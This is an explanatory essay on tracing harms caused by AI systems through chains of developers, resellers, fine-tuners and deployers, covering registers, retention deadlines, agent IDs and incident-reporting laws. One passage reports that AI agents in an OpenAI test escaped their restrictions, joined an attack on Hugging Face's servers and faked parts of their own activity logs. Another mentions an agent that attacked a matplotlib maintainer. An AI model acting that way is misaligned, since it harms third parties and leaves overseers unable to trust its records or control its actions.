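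Nestle (2009) reports in *Can food products be traced?* that a quarter of the facilities didn't know they had to keep records. In Europe, the campaign group foodwatch argued in its *Fitness Check on the General Food Law Regulation* (2017) that a lack of enforcement had helped a scandal over eggs tainted with the insecticide fipronil grow so large. But the group was lobbying for stricter rules, and one scandal isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

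The alternative is a central register to which every party reports each hand-off as it happens. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a similar registry for AI agents, which would give each agent a random 96-bit identifier and keep details about it in a central database. A register for tracing would also have to record who supplied what to whom.

| | Each party records its neighbours | A central register records everything |
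|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low until something goes wrong, then one inquiry per party | A filing for every hand-off, harmful or not |
| Business secrets | A firm reveals its own dealings, and only when asked | The operator can see every firm's suppliers and customers |
| Privacy | A thief who breaks in gets one firm's records | A thief who breaks in gets everyone's |
| Points of failure | One silent party can stop one trace | One outage or attack can stop every trace |

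Suppose a market has a million hand-offs a year and 100 harms worth tracing, each through four parties. At $5 a filing, the register would cost $5 million a year, or $50,000 per trace. Tracing through neighbours' records would cost $2,000 if each inquiry to a party costs $500, but it could take months, whereas searching the register might take minutes. The extra $48,000 could be well spent if a faulty model were still giving patients dangerous advice. It would be harder to justify for a tenant who has already been evicted, although she might still think a faster trace was worth the money.

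A register also depends on accurate filings, and the American register of subawards has included an erroneous one for a quintillion dollars. Companies' records of their direct suppliers and customers have some protection against errors because two parties record each hand-off. If a middleman won't talk, investigators can trace the product backwards from the middleman's customer and forwards from its supplier. They then know who handled the product, but can't prove that the goods the middleman received are the ones it passed on.

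A compromise would be for each party to keep the details and pass along only an identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet, and suggests mapping one to the other. An investigator with a global identifier would know which organisation to ask, and only that organisation could connect the identifier with a customer. This would avoid storing everybody's dealings in one place, but tracing would still depend on organisations answering investigators' requests.

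### One harm, two traces

Suppose the agency scored the tenant's claim on 3 March, and her lawyer starts work on 1 July, 120 days later. Each party has 28 days to answer and uses all 28.

In one version of the case, the software firm bought access to a hosted model from a small reseller. That reseller bought it from a larger one, which had an account with the developer.

| Party | Day the question arrives | How long it keeps requests | What the lawyer gets |
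|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 120 | Six years | The score and the software firm's name |
| Software firm | 148 | One year | The full request and answer, and the small reseller's name |
| Small reseller | 176 | 90 days | Invoices from the large reseller |
| Large reseller | 204 | Not at all, only monthly totals | The names of three developers it buys from |
| Developer | 232 | 30 days | Confirmation that the large reseller was a customer |

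The request can be traced only as far as the small reseller, which deleted its copy 86 days before it received the question. The lawyer can name every company in the chain, but she can't show whose model produced the score. The firm's log records a request for the developer's model, but either reseller could have substituted a cheaper one, as some sellers of shadow APIs apparently did.

If the investigation starts *d* days after the event and each party takes *t* days to answer, the *k*th party receives the question on day *d* + (*k* − 1)*t*. With *d* = 120 and *t* = 28, the developer, who is fifth in line, would have to keep the request for 232 days. If each party had to answer within two days, 128 days would be enough. Shorter deadlines therefore allow shorter retention, which is better for the privacy of people whose requests never need tracing.

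The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would cover the software firm and the agency, but not the resellers. On the day she starts, the lawyer could ask everyone she knows of to preserve their records, but she can't ask a reseller she hasn't heard of yet.

Suppose the developer published its model's weights instead. A university group fine-tuned the model on past benefit decisions, and somebody using a pseudonym fine-tuned that version to detect fraud. The software firm downloaded the result and runs it on its own machines.

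The lawyer has the firm's answer by day 176, as before, but this time the firm can also give her the model file, if it kept the version it used in March. An expert can then do a test that wasn't possible in the hosted trace, running the tenant's papers through the model again, then running the same facts written as if the tenant had filed in English, to see whether the score falls.

But the file came from an account that has since closed, and its model card named no parent, so the expert can't trace who handled the model earlier. A lineage test might still connect the file to the developer's base model. If she finds that the base model treats translated papers fairly, one of the fine-tuners probably introduced the fault, or the firm's own instructions triggered it. Without the version in between, she can't tell which fine-tuner it was.

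The two traces would need different fixes. The resellers would have to forward the request's code and keep it for most of a year. In the open-weight case, the file would have to include the parent model's identifier, and the hosting site would have to keep a way to contact whoever uploaded the file.

### Partial solutions and their uptake

AI companies publish their rules for using their models but much less about how customers actually use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Every company published its permitted and prohibited uses, but the average score was only 25% for usage data and 29% for the model's impact, which includes who uses it and in which products. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

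A developer can score well on the index without knowing where its model ends up. IBM and Writer did best on usage data, but both disclosed that they lacked important information from the companies deploying their models. The index gives developers credit for admitting what information they lack and naming whom they depend on for it, which is a sensible way to score openness.

The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the assessment. Wan and colleagues made the questions harder, replacing or changing all but nine, and included some new companies. But several companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Meanwhile, reports of AI incidents have been rising, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

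Only seven of the 13 developers said which other models theirs depended on. An AI bill of materials would make this information easier to find, because it lists a model's components, including datasets, licences and parent models, in a machine-readable format. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The basic fields that make a list valid were always complete, but information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often weak or missing.

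The researchers made the bills of materials themselves, so their results show how much uploaders had published, not how many companies use such documents. They also left out models with 100 downloads or fewer, which may well have poorer documentation. A bill of materials covers only what went into a model, so even a perfect one for the scoring tool would lead to the base model but not to the benefits agency.

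Proposals for agents go further. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's ID could help people respond to an incident and stop the particular agent causing it, much as an operating system can stop one program without shutting down the rest. Websites could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID, which would give operators a reason to adopt IDs. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link to the agent that created it. If such an ID also led to the agent's operator, the matplotlib maintainer might have been able to find out who ran the agent that attacked him.

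*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs for individual agents, not just for types of agent, along with logs of everything the agents do and pass to one another. It notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires such logging. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers delegation from beginning to end. It also warns that anyone with a copy of a model can run it many times at once, so an ID can't guarantee that only one agent is using it unless it is tied to a particular machine.

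A log can be good evidence of what an AI agent did only if the agent can't edit it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their restrictions, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Tracing the attack took days even though the chain had very few links and OpenAI had its own logs to consult.

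California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. A state official told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", and one legislator said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, but because of the threshold, a report of the tenant's eviction would probably not lead to any action.

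AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's incident-reporting law with those passed by New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report. In November 2026 California's government recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not law. All three states' rules apply to developers of the largest models, so they wouldn't make a reseller or a software firm explain its part in a harm.

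### Objections, and who should keep what

A system that can trace every harmful request can also trace the harmless ones, including people's questions to AI models about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A government could use the records to find out who asked what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

One partial solution is for the developer to store only a hash of each request and answer, while the software firm keeps the text. If the firm later produced the tenant's file, the developer could hash it and check that it matched the stored hash. The firm would have to add a long random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every score from 0 to 100 and see which result matched. This method protects the tenant's privacy from the developer, but it prevents the developer from searching old requests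 for misuse, and it fails if the firm loses the text.

Another worry is that large firms can afford compliance departments and small ones can't. This is a stronger objection to a central register than to having each firm record its direct suppliers and customers, since small firms already keep invoices. The EU's food rule covers businesses of all sizes and lets them decide how to keep the information. Matching every request to the model that answered it would cost more, but aggregators and cloud companies could build that into their services so their smallest customers wouldn't have to do it themselves.

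Open models raise a harder problem, because nobody could lawfully publish weights for anyone to download if the law required developers to know every end user. It makes more sense to ask publishers to take steps before release, such as signing the file, naming the parent model and giving a contact address. A company that uses the model to make decisions about people can then keep the exact file, a record of where it came from and the company's own logs. A hobbyist who runs the model at home would have no duties. This would leave some harms untraceable, including many deepfakes, but a stricter rule might mostly drive away careful publishers.

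Records can also pile up unread, as the reports from the EU's monitors in Libya did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California must decide early on how to triage information about incidents. Regulators could copy the American food audit by picking 40 benefit decisions a year, trying to trace each one back to a model, and publishing how many attempts succeeded. Companies would then learn which of their records were useless before anyone needed them to trace a harm.

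Scaling the duties to the risk would help with most of these problems. Suppose 1% of a provider's requests concern benefits, medical treatment or similar matters, and the provider keeps these for two years and everything else for 30 days. The average retention time is:

0.01 × 730 + 0.99 × 30 = 37 days

That is about a twentieth of what it would be if the provider kept everything for two years. But the provider doesn't know which requests are important, because that depends on the end use. The software firm would have to mark them, and every reseller would have to pass the mark on. A firm with something to hide could leave its requests unmarked, so the law would need to penalize that too.

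Assigning each record to whoever can make it most easily is more practical than putting the main duty on the party with the most control, because control is split. The developer can refuse a request, but only the agency can decide whether a high score stops someone's payments. The agency should record what it did with the score, the firm should record its instructions and the text, each reseller should record where it sent the request, and whoever runs the model should record which version answered. No single party could keep all four records, even if the one running the model is a large company and the others are small.

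### Why tracing doesn't replace assessment

Tracing starts after somebody has noticed a harm, whereas an assessment beforehand has to cover who might be hurt, whether the use is acceptable, and whether to go ahead at all. Perfect records of the identity card project would show who built the database and which officers searched it for protesters, but not that anyone had considered, before the handover, whether the police should have access.

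Companies might do that thinking in advance if they believe a harm could be traced to them. How strongly this motivates them depends on how many harms come to light. In the earlier example, the software firm could buy a $60,000 test that cut expected losses by $300,000. Suppose victims realise what happened in only one case in five, and lawyers can trace half of those cases. The firm then expects to pay for a tenth of the harm it causes, so the test saves it only $30,000 and isn't worth buying.

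If every trace succeeded, the saving would rise to $60,000, and the firm would just break even. Better tracing can't raise it further, because people can only trace harms they notice. Many tenants with wrongly high scores would assume the agency had its reasons.

An assessor also needs information that isn't in any log, such as how caseworkers plan to use a score and what tenants can do if it is wrong. The assessment has to happen while somebody can still delay or refuse the project. Earlier traces can improve later assessments. If they show that three agencies' tools marked down translated papers, a fourth agency has good reason to test for this before buying a tool, although this doesn't help the first three agencies' tenants.
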